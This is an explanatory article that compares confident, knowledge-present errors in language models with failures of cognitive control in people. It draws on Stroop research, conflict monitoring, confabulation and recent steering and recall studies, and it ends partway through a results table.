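# Confident language model errors as failures to suppress a dominant wrong response

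## Cognitive control and how a language model chooses an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Models often give wrong answers because their training didn't include the relevant fact. Some errors need another explanation, because the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence but gives the right one when the question is worded differently.

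An altered riddle provides an example. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, the boy goes to hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "he is my son". The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Several leading chatbots of 2024 and 2025 gave the same answer to a version that stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. Such models easily answer the question without the familiar wording, when they are simply told that a surgeon is a boy's father and asked how the two are related.

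A *confident error* is a wrong answer that a model gives high probability or repeats consistently. *Knowledge present* means that the model produces or recognises the right answer under some other prompt or measurement. When both hold, there are at least three possible explanations for the mistake. The first, from psychology, is that practice has made "the mother" the strongest answer, and the model gives it because nothing suppresses it. The second is that the model never retrieved the right answer in response to the question. This is hard to believe for the riddle, whose text contains the right answer, but much easier to believe for a fact stored in the model. The third is that training rewards models for committing to an answer.

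The first explanation rests on research into *cognitive control*. *Cognitive Control* (Cooper, 2010) uses the term for whatever processes generate or regulate behaviour beyond learned links between a stimulus and a response. Loosely, these processes let a person follow a goal or rule when habit would lead to a different action. Most of the theory developed around a single laboratory task.

### The Stroop task

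In the task that John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, a person sees colour words in coloured ink and must name the ink colour while ignoring the word. On an incongruent trial the word and ink colour differ, as when GREEN appears in red ink and the correct response is "red". On a congruent trial they match. Neutral trials, which use a row of Xs or a word unrelated to colour, provide the baseline.

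The results are very stable. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) puts the time to read a colour word at 350 to 450 milliseconds and the time to name a colour at 550 to 650. A conflicting word slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds, while an agreeing word speeds it up by only 20 to 50. Ink colour has almost no effect on reading. Reading the word is the *dominant response* (psychologists say "prepotent"), the one a person would give by default because practice has made it strongest. *Interference* is how much this response impairs the right answer compared with the neutral trial.

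Even when the colour appeared 400 milliseconds before the word, it did not disturb reading. This is evidence against the explanation that words interfere with colour naming because reading is faster, since giving the colour a head start should then reverse the effect. With enough practice, shapes can interfere with colour naming too. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names, then showed them the shapes in conflicting colours. After one day of practice, the ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no influence on naming the ink. After 20 days, with 144 trials per shape each day, the pattern had reversed, and a shape with a conflicting name interfered strongly with colour naming.

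Naming a colour was thus dominant against one competing response and weak against another, and practice changed their relative strengths. Because dominance is relative, any attempt to apply the idea to language models, including the Stroop-type tests that researchers have since given them, has to measure a habit against the particular answer it competes with.

### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how such strengths could produce the whole pattern. It has one pathway for ink colour and one for words. Each runs from input units through a layer of intermediate units to the same two output units, "red" and "green". Two more units represent the task, "respond to the colour" and "respond to the word", and each connects only to the intermediate units of its own pathway.

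The difference in strength comes from training. Each round of training included every word pattern but included each colour pattern with a probability of only one in ten, so the network got about ten times as much training in reading as in colour naming. It was trained with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its contribution to the error and is also used to train today's language models. This made the connections in the word pathway stronger. The training set contained no conflicts between word and ink colour, so the network was not trained to resolve them.

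The effect of the task units depends on the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts each unit's input into its activity. The function is steep around zero and nearly flat far below it. Every intermediate unit has a built-in input of about −4, which leaves it almost inactive and hardly responsive to other input. When a task unit switches on, it adds enough input to cancel the −4 for the units in its own pathway, making them responsive.

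With no task unit on, the trained connection from the word RED sends 2.63 to its intermediate unit, for a total of −1.37 and an activity of 0.20. Red ink sends 2.20 to the corresponding colour unit, for a total of −1.80 and an activity of 0.14. The word's onward connections are also stronger, so its lead grows at the output and the network reads the word. When the colour-naming unit comes on, the colour unit's total rises to 2.20 and its activity to 0.90, while the word unit's activity stays at 0.20. The network then names the colour, but the word unit's activity still reaches the output and, on an incongruent trial, supports the wrong response.

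That leak is the interference, which is too weak to determine the answer but delays the right one. The network's output stage accumulates evidence for each response over time. At each step, the average amount it adds is proportional to that response's activity minus that of its strongest rival. The network gives the first response whose total reaches a fixed threshold. When the difference in activity is smaller, the network takes longer to respond and, because the process is noisy, is more likely to make an error.

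Healthy adults doing this task are usually slow but seldom wrong, whereas the problem with language models is their errors. The two-pathway network partly connects the two cases, because it treats a slow correct answer and a habitual error as points on one scale. If the input from the task unit weakens, the margin shrinks until it changes sign, and the network then gives the dominant response.

*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent model, which suggests that interference may not be a defect. The researchers connected a map of colours to a map of colour words and varied how strongly the written word could influence the outcome. A stronger influence gave faster responses but more errors on incongruent trials. At the setting that best balanced speed against errors, the model named the colour correctly on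 all congruent trials and on 83% of incongruent ones. Interference then looks like a side effect of a system that works well overall. But the balance depends on the score that the researchers chose to optimise. The model also always names the colour, so it cannot explain how a person switches between tasks, which requires something like the task units.

### Control as a bias signal

*An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) develops the task units into a theory of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps the current goal active and sends "bias signals" to other regions. These signals favour one route between stimulus and response over another, but do not carry the answer themselves. Miller and Cohen compare this role to that of a railway switch operator, who directs the trains without being part of the track.

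Their everyday example is crossing a street. Someone from a country where traffic keeps to the right habitually looks left first, which is the wrong way in England. The visitor can look the right way as long as the thought "I am in England" remains active, and may manage several streets in a row, but the old habit returns when that thought lapses. The visitor still knows the fact and would state it correctly if asked, so this is close to a confident error by a language model that has the relevant knowledge. If the visitor stays long enough, practice strengthens the new habit until it no longer depends on the reminder.

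The effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex fit the theory. Patients find the Stroop task hard, especially when the instructions keep changing. In a card-sorting test, they learn the first rule without much trouble but fail to adapt when the rule changes. They can often still perform the parts of a complex action but have trouble coordinating them. One patient making coffee, for example, stirred it before adding the cream.

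### Measuring conflict

Something has to determine how much control a situation needs. According to the conflict-monitoring hypothesis, which Botvinick and his co-workers put forward in 2001, the brain registers *conflict*, meaning that two incompatible answers are active at the same time, and responds by strengthening control. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (2007), write the measure in its simplest form as a sum over all pairs of responses:

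E = Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of two competing responses, and each pair counts once. With two responses, the measure is their product. If one has an activity of 0.9 and the other 0, conflict is zero. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.09, and at 0.9 and 0.8 it is 0.72. A strong wrong answer therefore produces no conflict unless the right answer is also active.

This formula can mislead when applied to a language model's output probabilities, because they must add up to one, while activities in the Stroop network can all be high together. If a model gives its wrong answer a probability of 95%, the right answer has at most 5%, and the product cannot exceed 0.0475, even if the two answers competed strongly earlier in the computation. Low conflict in the final probabilities therefore shows little about that earlier competition.

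In the simulations, the control value for each trial is a weighted average of the previous value and a rescaled score of the conflict on the previous trial. It determines how strongly the task unit supports colour naming. This reproduces the well-known finding that interference is smaller in a block of trials where conflicts are common. But people also adapt to individual words. When a single list mixes words that usually appear in a conflicting colour with words that usually appear in a matching one, interference is smaller for the first group. Blais and colleagues found that the original design could not reproduce this. With control acting on the whole colour pathway, incongruent trials took about 164 processing cycles longer than congruent ones for both groups of words. When they let control act separately on each colour, the difference was 191.5 cycles for the mostly matching words and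 161.3 for the mostly conflicting ones. A single control setting for the whole pathway is therefore too crude, at least as a model of people.

Control can also be in place before any conflict appears. *Task Conflict and Proactive Control* (Kalanthroff, Davelaar and colleagues, 2017) builds on a distinction between *proactive* control, which a person sets up in advance, and *reactive* control, which conflict triggers. Instructions in a prompt resemble proactive control, and a system that starts to reason at length only when it detects conflict would be using reactive control. The paper also separates conflict between answers from conflict between tasks. The word RED in red ink offers only one answer, yet it still invites reading when the task is to name the ink color. People normally respond faster on such trials than on neutral ones, which show rows of Xs. When experimenters made 75% of the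 trials neutral, so that people relaxed their control, responses to the matching words became slower than responses to the Xs. Conflict between tasks can evidently slow people down even when both tasks lead to the same answer, and a measure based only on competing answers will miss it.

### Does control suppress anything?

The two-pathway network performs the Stroop task by strengthening colour naming, not by holding back the urge to read, although people often describe the task as a test of inhibition. In the calculation above, the task unit raised the colour unit from 0.14 to 0.90 and left the word unit unchanged. Cooper says explicitly that in the standard model and its successor, control amplifies the input to colour naming and no mechanism inhibits word reading. *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, likewise describes control as excitatory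 support for the weaker pathway.

*Suppression* lowers the support for the wrong answer, while *boosting* raises the support for the right answer, which can also make it win. Cohen and colleagues, who built the network, wrote that they did not know whether attention mainly excites the relevant units, inhibits the irrelevant ones, or does some of both, as they suspected. They implemented the simpler scheme. Miller and Cohen argued more firmly that the prefrontal cortex only biases the competition, and that inhibition then happens locally because rival responses inhibit each other. In their account, the word loses support because the colour gains it.

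*In Opposition to Inhibition* (MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues, 2003) is the most direct attack on inhibition as a psychological explanation. MacLeod and colleagues argued that psychologists habitually call any drop in performance "inhibition" and then cite the drop as evidence that an inhibiting process exists, which is circular. They did not dispute inhibition between neurons, which is an established fact. They proposed calling the drop a *cost* and explaining it by two other processes. Memory automatically retrieves earlier responses, and when these conflict with what the present task requires, resolving the conflict takes time and sometimes fails.

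For a long time, the best-known evidence for inhibition was a delay in naming ink colours. A person who has just named the blue ink of the word RED is slower than usual to say "red" to a word in red ink on the next trial. Two explanations predict this delay. One is that the person pushed "red" below its resting level while ignoring it, and it has not yet recovered. The other is that the colour red brings back the memory of the previous trial, where "red" was the thing to ignore, and this memory conflicts with the present task.

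MacLeod and colleagues apply the same reasoning to older adults, who are more affected by distracting information. Older adults may fail to inhibit what is irrelevant, or they may equally well fail to enhance what is relevant. MacLeod and colleagues prefer the second explanation because it does not require an extra process. They also cite an analysis by Larry Jacoby and others, who traced older people's habitual errors to weaker recollection. In this analysis, people follow the habit because they do not recall the memory that should have overruled it. In people, then, a failure of recall can look very much like a failure of control. The first two explanations of confident errors in language models face the same problem.

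Some evidence supports a separate ability to inhibit. Cooper discusses an influential study in which Akira Miyake and others gave 137 people nine simple tasks, including the Stroop task. Scores on the three tasks meant to require inhibition were correlated, and formed a factor distinct from switching between tasks and from updating memory. But the statistics do not show what process the three tasks share. If the standard Stroop model is right, Cooper argues, people may differ in how well they amplify the relevant pathway, and "inhibition" would be the wrong name for the factor. Other models do include real suppression. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe one in which a prefrontal circuit inhibits habitual responses. When inhibition was reduced and errors were made more likely, the model performed much like patients with prefrontal damage. This fit is some support for real suppression, though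 the network without an inhibiting control unit also fits a lot of data.

Behaviour alone has not settled whether control raises one activity or lowers the other, partly because the evidence for a response at the output stage of the two-pathway network depends on the difference between the two. Activities of 0.9 and 0.5 produce the same average rate of evidence as 0.6 and 0.2, so an experimenter who sees only responses and reaction times cannot tell which change occurred. With a language model, researchers can also examine the internal activity.

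### From a question to the next token

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the list, and the running total at each position is called the *residual stream*.

Layers contain two kinds of parts. *Attention heads* fetch information from other positions in the text, so that a head working at the end of the altered riddle could bring forward the word "father". *Feed-forward layers* process each position separately, and seem to hold much of what a model has learned about the world. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into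 probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The model then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again.

Unlike the Stroop network, a standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it cannot spend longer on a difficult one. Interference therefore has to be measured as lost support for the right answer, compared with a matched neutral question. The model can get extra time only through *thinking*, text that it generates as reasoning before its final answer. A transformer also has no built-in task unit. The instruction "ignore the usual solution" is given as more tokens, and its influence ends up in the same residual stream as the habit it is supposed to override. Researchers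 have to find out whether some part of a trained model plays the role of the colour-naming unit.

Researchers have several tools for studying how a model chooses an answer. The *logit lens* converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if it were the final one, to show roughly which answers the model favours at that stage. It can mislead, particularly in early layers, where information may be in a form that doesn't suit the final conversion. *Activation patching* copies internal activations from one run into another, for instance from a plainly worded question into a riddle, to see whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the model matters to the answer, although the reason may remain unclear. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to make certain answers more likely, but it often changes other behaviour as well.

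### Two repairs with the same margin

Suppose the altered riddle leaves a model with three possible answers. In this example, with invented numbers, the right answer, "father", has a logit of 2, and the wrong answers, "mother" and "uncle", have logits of 4 and 1. Softmax gives "mother" 84% and "father" 11%, so the model makes a confident error. We can compare two repairs of equal size, lowering the logit of "mother" by 4 and raising the logit of "father" by 4.

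| | "father" (right) | "mother" (wrong) | "uncle" (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | logit 2, 11% | logit 4, 84% | logit 1, 4% |
| Suppression: wrong answer lowered by 4 | logit 2, 67% | logit 0, 9% | logit 1, 24% |
| Boosting: right answer raised by 4 | logit 6, 88% | logit 4, 12% | logit 1, 0.6% |

Both repairs work, and each leaves the right answer's logit exactly 2 above the wrong one's. The odds of the right answer against "mother" are therefore e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Many experiments report only this margin, which doesn't show whether an intervention suppressed the wrong answer or boosted the right one.

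The difference between suppression and boosting shows in the third answer, "uncle". Suppression leaves "father" 1 point ahead of "uncle", as before, and part of the probability that "mother" loses goes to "uncle". Boosting puts "father" 5 points ahead of "uncle" and leaves "mother" 3 points ahead of "uncle", as before. Suppression alone therefore corrects an error only if the right answer ranks second. If "uncle" had started with a logit of 3, ahead of "father", suppressing "mother" would have made "uncle" the most likely answer, with 71% to 26% for "father". Boosting "father" by the same amount would still have given it 84%.

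Researchers cannot use this check when a question allows only two answers, such as yes or no. Softmax over two options is the logistic function of the margin, the same function that the units in the Stroop network use, so equal margins give identical probabilities. The raw logits are of limited help because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability, so lowering "no" by 4 has the same effect on the output as raising "yes" by 4. To separate suppression from boosting in this case, researchers have to trace what individual parts of the model contribute to each answer or add a neutral token as a reference point.

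## The view that confident errors are failures of suppression

In a plain quiz format, the small open model Mistral-7B correctly answers that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, put the same question after an instruction to give replies grounded in facts and precision, and the model answered "Pacific Ocean". The Pacific contains most of the world's deep-sea trenches, so a model has probably read "trench" near "Pacific" much more often than near "Indian". If that association caused the error, the suppression view would say that four conditions held together:

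1. The model has the knowledge. Another prompt or measurement brings out "Indian Ocean".
2. The right answer is active in this context. The question as worded gives "Indian Ocean" more support than it gives an arbitrary ocean, although not enough to win.
3. A competitor is stronger because of training. Here that is "Pacific Ocean", the dominant response.
4. Information that should settle the matter is represented in the model but fails to tip the balance.

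The last condition makes this a theory of control. Without it, the view would be only that the strongest answer wins, which is true of nearly every answer a model gives. In the Stroop task, the deciding information is the instruction to name the ink, and in the altered riddle it is the statement that the surgeon is the boy's father. Trivia questions fit less well, because the question about the trench contains no such information and can be settled only by knowing the fact. The instruction to be accurate might count, but it does not favour one ocean over another.

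The name "failure of suppression" also claims slightly more than the four conditions do, since boosting "Indian" would have corrected the answer too.

### What the view predicts

Let *h* be the support that habit gives the wrong answer and *r* the support that the question gives the right one. Let *c* be the help from control, meaning whatever it adds to the right answer plus whatever it takes away from the wrong one. If no third answer matters, the probability of the wrong answer is

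P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − r − c)))

Suppose *r* and *c* add up to 3. A competitor with a strength of 2 wins 27% of the time, one with a strength of 4 wins 73%, and one with a strength of 6 wins 95%. Errors should become more common as the competitor gets stronger, if the right answer and the help from control stay the same. Errors caused by the strongest competitors should also be the most confident, because confidence reflects how far ahead the winner is, not whether it is true. Weakening the competitor should let the right answer win more often. If the competitor's strength falls from 6 to 2, the right answer wins 73% of the time.

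The prediction about weakening the competitor best distinguishes this view from the explanation that the model failed to recall the answer. If the question never activated "Indian Ocean", then weakening "Pacific" should make the model just as likely to answer "Atlantic" as "Indian Ocean". The other two predictions are weaker tests, because a strong default answer would also win often, and by a wide margin, if it had no rival.

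### Versions of the view

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to an answer inside a language model. A fast associative pathway relies on words that often occur together, while a slower contextual pathway works out what the words mean in the prompt. When one prompt describes a concert, mentions a bass and asks whether it is a fish, the model Olmo 2 answers yes. Another prompt concerns a little-known man called Elon Ganor, but "Elon" and "tech" together are so strongly associated with Elon Musk that Musk becomes the answer.

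To measure the competition, Bhatia and colleagues traced the links between concepts inside each model and divided the total strength of the correct contextual links by that of all active links. Models with lower average scores gave false answers more often, with a correlation of −0.863. Part of that correlation is unsurprising, because the score comes from the final layer, close to the output it is supposed to predict. The ratio also gives the same score, 0.2, to two different kinds of error. In one, a correct pathway with a strength of 2 competes with a habitual one of 8, which looks like a failure of control. In the other, a barely active correct pathway of 0.5 competes with a modest habitual one of 2, which looks more like a failure of recall.

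*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It attributes the errors to impaired "evaluative control" over misleading representations rather than to absent retrieval. When the models answered truthfully, the parts that the researchers associate with retrieval had stronger links to those they associate with checking. When the models answered falsely, the retrieval parts had stronger links to each other. True and false answers therefore differ internally, but names such as "Veracity-Check Module" are the researchers' own labels, and a difference in links does not show that a check took place and failed.

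A more radical version of this view holds that language models lack a control system that could suppress the wrong response. *Automatic Minds* (2025) starts from a theory by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which one system automatically settles competition between routine actions and a supervisory system steps in when the situation is new. According to the paper, language models have only the automatic system, and asking them to "think step by step" makes them simulate the supervisory one.

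This goes too far if it means that a model cannot override a habit without such help. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions not to use a particular word. When the word would otherwise have had a probability of at least 0.8, the instruction worked in 465 cases and failed in 438. Failures were concentrated among words that were already likely, as the suppression view predicts, but the instruction still worked in about half of these high-probability cases, so it must have some control over the output.

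Song, Han and Goodman (2026) take a position between these two in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They say that inhibitory control is weak in language models, which often stick to learned patterns when the context changes. This is a reasonable description of behaviour, but as an explanation it is open to the charge of circularity that MacLeod and colleagues made about inhibition in people.

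### Errors despite knowledge

Whatever the cause, language models sometimes give a wrong answer with certainty even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues classify errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
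| Knowledge absent | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model saw three solved examples and then answered every question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six responses were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. By this test, the models knew the answers to about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of the Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong responses, and the researchers left those out.

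This is a fairly strict test of knowledge, since a lucky guess is unlikely to be right six times. Failing it is less reliable evidence that the model lacks the fact because, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge, a model can store a fact that this prompt never elicits. Some errors in the "knowledge absent" group may therefore be failures of recall.

The next step was to ask the known questions again with altered prompts. Some included instructions to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant or otherwise distinctive speaker, and some resembled ordinary requests to an assistant. Others contained a story, with deliberate typing errors, about a weaker student called Bob who only has to pass a test. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. The story about Bob usually produced the highest error rate, but the difference was small.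 For Gemma on TriviaQA, the rate was 4.2% with the story and 4.0% with instructions to be truthful.

The altered prompts also contained only one solved example, while the knowledge test had three. Some of the errors may therefore come from having fewer examples rather than from the new wording. The knowledge would still be real, but this difference makes it harder to tell what triggered the errors.

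### Checking the split with steering

To check that they had separated the two kinds of error correctly, Simhi and colleagues used steering. They averaged the model's internal activity over wrong answers, did the same for right answers, and used the difference as a direction:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the activity during the current answer, F the average for factual answers, H the average for wrong ones, and α the strength of the steering. They applied steering to the 48 attention heads whose activity best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the knowledge.

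On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, and 5% to 7% of the others. The paper reports a reduction of at most 22% where the knowledge is present and under 8% where it is absent. The gap appeared in every model and every type of prompt, which is good evidence that the classification captures a real difference.

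Steering failed to correct about four in five of the errors made despite knowing the answer, and its success with the others does not show what caused these. The direction F − H pushes towards the activity seen with right answers and away from the activity seen with wrong ones, so it may boost the right answer, suppress the wrong one, or do both. It might also restore a failed recall, which would produce the same improvement without any competition between answers.

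### How certain the models are

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and *semantic entropy*, which is low when repeated answers to a question mostly have the same meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from errors, using equal numbers of both.

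Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were classified as certain. For Mistral-7B, combining the error rates under ordinary-looking prompts with the shares based on token probability suggests that certain errors affected roughly 1% of the known TriviaQA questions and 4% of the known Natural Questions. Although these errors are a minority, they are troublesome because people tend to trust a confident answer. Methods that rely on the model's uncertainty, or on prompting it to reflect, did much worse on them than on errors in general.

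An error can also count as "certain" at a fairly modest probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same team, found that 10% to 40% of errors made despite knowledge of the right answer passed the cut-off for certainty. In one test of Mistral-7B, the cut-off was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of these errors exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Training that teaches models to commit to an answer would explain this increase at least as well as a failure of control would.

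Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty errors fell on the same questions across different sets of ordinary-looking prompts more often than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap averaged 41%, against 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. The suppression view offers a natural explanation, since a wrong answer strongly associated with a question should be hard to suppress however the question is introduced.

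The three models had learned many of the same facts, with an overlap of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, where 1 would mean identical sets. But among questions whose answers two models had both learned, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16. If strong competitors came mainly from associations common in public text, different models should fail on many of the same questions. Either a competitor's strength depends heavily on the details of each model's training, or something less stable than a strong learned response causes many of these errors.

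Simhi and colleagues also had to provoke the errors to study them, and errors in everyday use may have other causes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) started instead with questions that models got wrong in their original wording. They reworded each question without adding hints, and varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. If the model answered correctly with any of these changes, they called the original error a *semantic illusion*. The term comes from research on people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. About 62% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions.

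That figure may overstate how common accessible knowledge is, because the test is much easier to pass than one requiring six right answers out of six. Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues also count an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt, so many of their semantic illusions may not be confident errors in the sense of having high probability or being repeated consistently.

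### The comparison with human confabulation

Kim and colleagues used the term *confabulations* for errors that no rewording corrected. In clinical use, confabulations are false memories that a person produces without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, had already proposed the term as a better metaphor than "hallucination". Researchers don't agree on what it should mean for a language model. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to arbitrary wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, which is almost the opposite of Kim and colleagues' usage.

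One clinical form of confabulation looks like a failure of suppression. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a blood vessel ruptured in her brain. She believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Most of these false ideas come from real experience, usually habits, so what the patients say was often true once.

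Schnider proposes that the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes, normally marks memories that have nothing to do with the present. In his main test, people view a long series of pictures and point out repetitions. On the first run, any familiar picture is a repetition. On the second run, every picture is familiar from the first, and people must accept only those that have already appeared in the current run. Healthy people find this easy, and other patients with severe memory loss do about as well as they did on the first run. The confabulating patients increasingly accept pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run.

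Recordings of brain activity suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person recognises its content. Schnider links the filter to the ability to give up an expectation that no longer comes true. In another test, confabulating patients did as well as other patients with memory loss at learning which of two faces would carry a target, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. Unlike the Stroop network, where control only strengthens colour naming, this theory includes a signal that excludes memories.

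The parallel has limits. Schnider's patients did no worse than other patients with equally severe memory loss on tests of general executive function, which include many standard tests of cognitive control. If Schnider is right, they lack one specific filter. Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and others instead explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval, in which patients search memory badly and do not properly check the content of what they recall. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain damage, links both confabulation and strategic retrieval to a neighbouring and partly overlapping region. Schnider accepts that both problems may contribute in some patients. So even in people, it is unclear how much of the failure lies in control and how much in recall.

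It is also unclear whether the truth competes with the false memory at all. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who have a great "feeling of rightness" and strongly resist correction. The psychiatrist had evidence of a hospital all around her, but nothing in Schnider's account suggests that the thought "I am a patient here" was active and lost to her false belief, so there may have been no competing thought to suppress.

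A looser version of the comparison, found in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, treats confabulation as the filling of gaps in memory. This is doubtful as a general account of the human disorder, because confabulating patients do not invent an answer for every gap. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that they usually say "I don't know" when asked what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975.

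### Confident errors in healthy people

Healthy people also make confident errors, and psychologists have measured these more systematically. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) summarises a theory in which a person choosing between two answers samples cues from memory, picks the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more those cues agree. People with similar backgrounds draw on similar cues, so they are more confident in more popular answers. The popular answer is usually right, but when researchers deliberately chose questions where it was wrong, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports this result for some 20 different tasks.

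This supports the prediction that confidence reflects how much stronger the winning answer is than its competitors. But the theory doesn't require a failure of control, because the cues may favour the wrong answer. Many people who gave a popular wrong answer may never have known the right one.

Studies of correction test this view more specifically. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, found that people who learn the right answer after an error remember it better if they were confident in the error, an effect known as *hypercorrection*. They noted that the opposite would be expected if a confident error were a person's strongest response, because it should then be hard to replace. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, again found a positive correlation between confidence in an error and later recall of the correction, averaging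 0.29 in an experiment with 29 students.

On its own, hypercorrection makes confident errors look less stubborn than the suppression view suggests, but the old answer does not disappear. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week* (2011) found that when people failed to correct an error on a delayed test, they were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had first given it with high confidence. As with the visitor crossing a street in England, the dominant response stays strong, and people give the right answer only while something keeps it available. Here they depend on remembering the correction, so the failure is again partly one of recall.

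### Knowledge and certainty without proof of competition

The experiments of Simhi and colleagues show that a model can have the knowledge to answer correctly and still give a wrong answer with high certainty. They do not show that the right answer was active when the model gave the wrong one, or that information that should have settled the question was present but had too little effect. In the Java Trench example, "Indian Ocean" may have been a strong candidate that lost to a stronger "Pacific". The altered prompt may equally have failed to activate "Indian Ocean" at all, leaving "Pacific" with no serious rival. Both accounts predict that the model would answer correctly at first and wrongly after the prompt changed.

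High certainty does not show whether a wrong answer beat a competing right answer or had no rival, and it may count slightly against competition. An answer without a rival would naturally receive a high probability, whereas two strong candidates would often have similar probabilities. Simhi and colleagues say that the low-certainty errors suggest a retrieval failure, but a near tie between the right answer and a habitual one would also produce low certainty. The gap between the two most likely tokens cannot settle this unless researchers check whether the second token begins the right answer.

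## The view that the right answer was never recalled

On the recall view, a model that places the Java Trench in the Pacific has stored the right answer but does not recall it when asked. This *recall failure* leaves *r*, the question's support for the right answer, close to zero. The model still has to continue the text, so it gives another answer that fits the question. Suppressing that answer would not help the model recall the right one.

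The largest study behind this view is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). In the title, an empty shelf is a fact that the model never learned, and a lost key is one that it learned but can't recall. The researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models with and without thinking. Each model answered every question eight times in each condition, and another language model graded the more than 4 million answers.

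### Storing a fact and knowing it

One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has stored, or *encoded*, this fact, Calderon and colleagues show it the Wikipedia paragraph up to Paterson's name. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing name. Four other questions test knowledge without the paragraph. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. Another four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

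The score for a question *q* is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = right / (right + wrong)

A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It *knows* the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four open questions. The encoding tests never allow thinking, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it had not stored.

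These measures sort the facts into five groups. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for four of the models.

| | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, never known | Not encoded, never known | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
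| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

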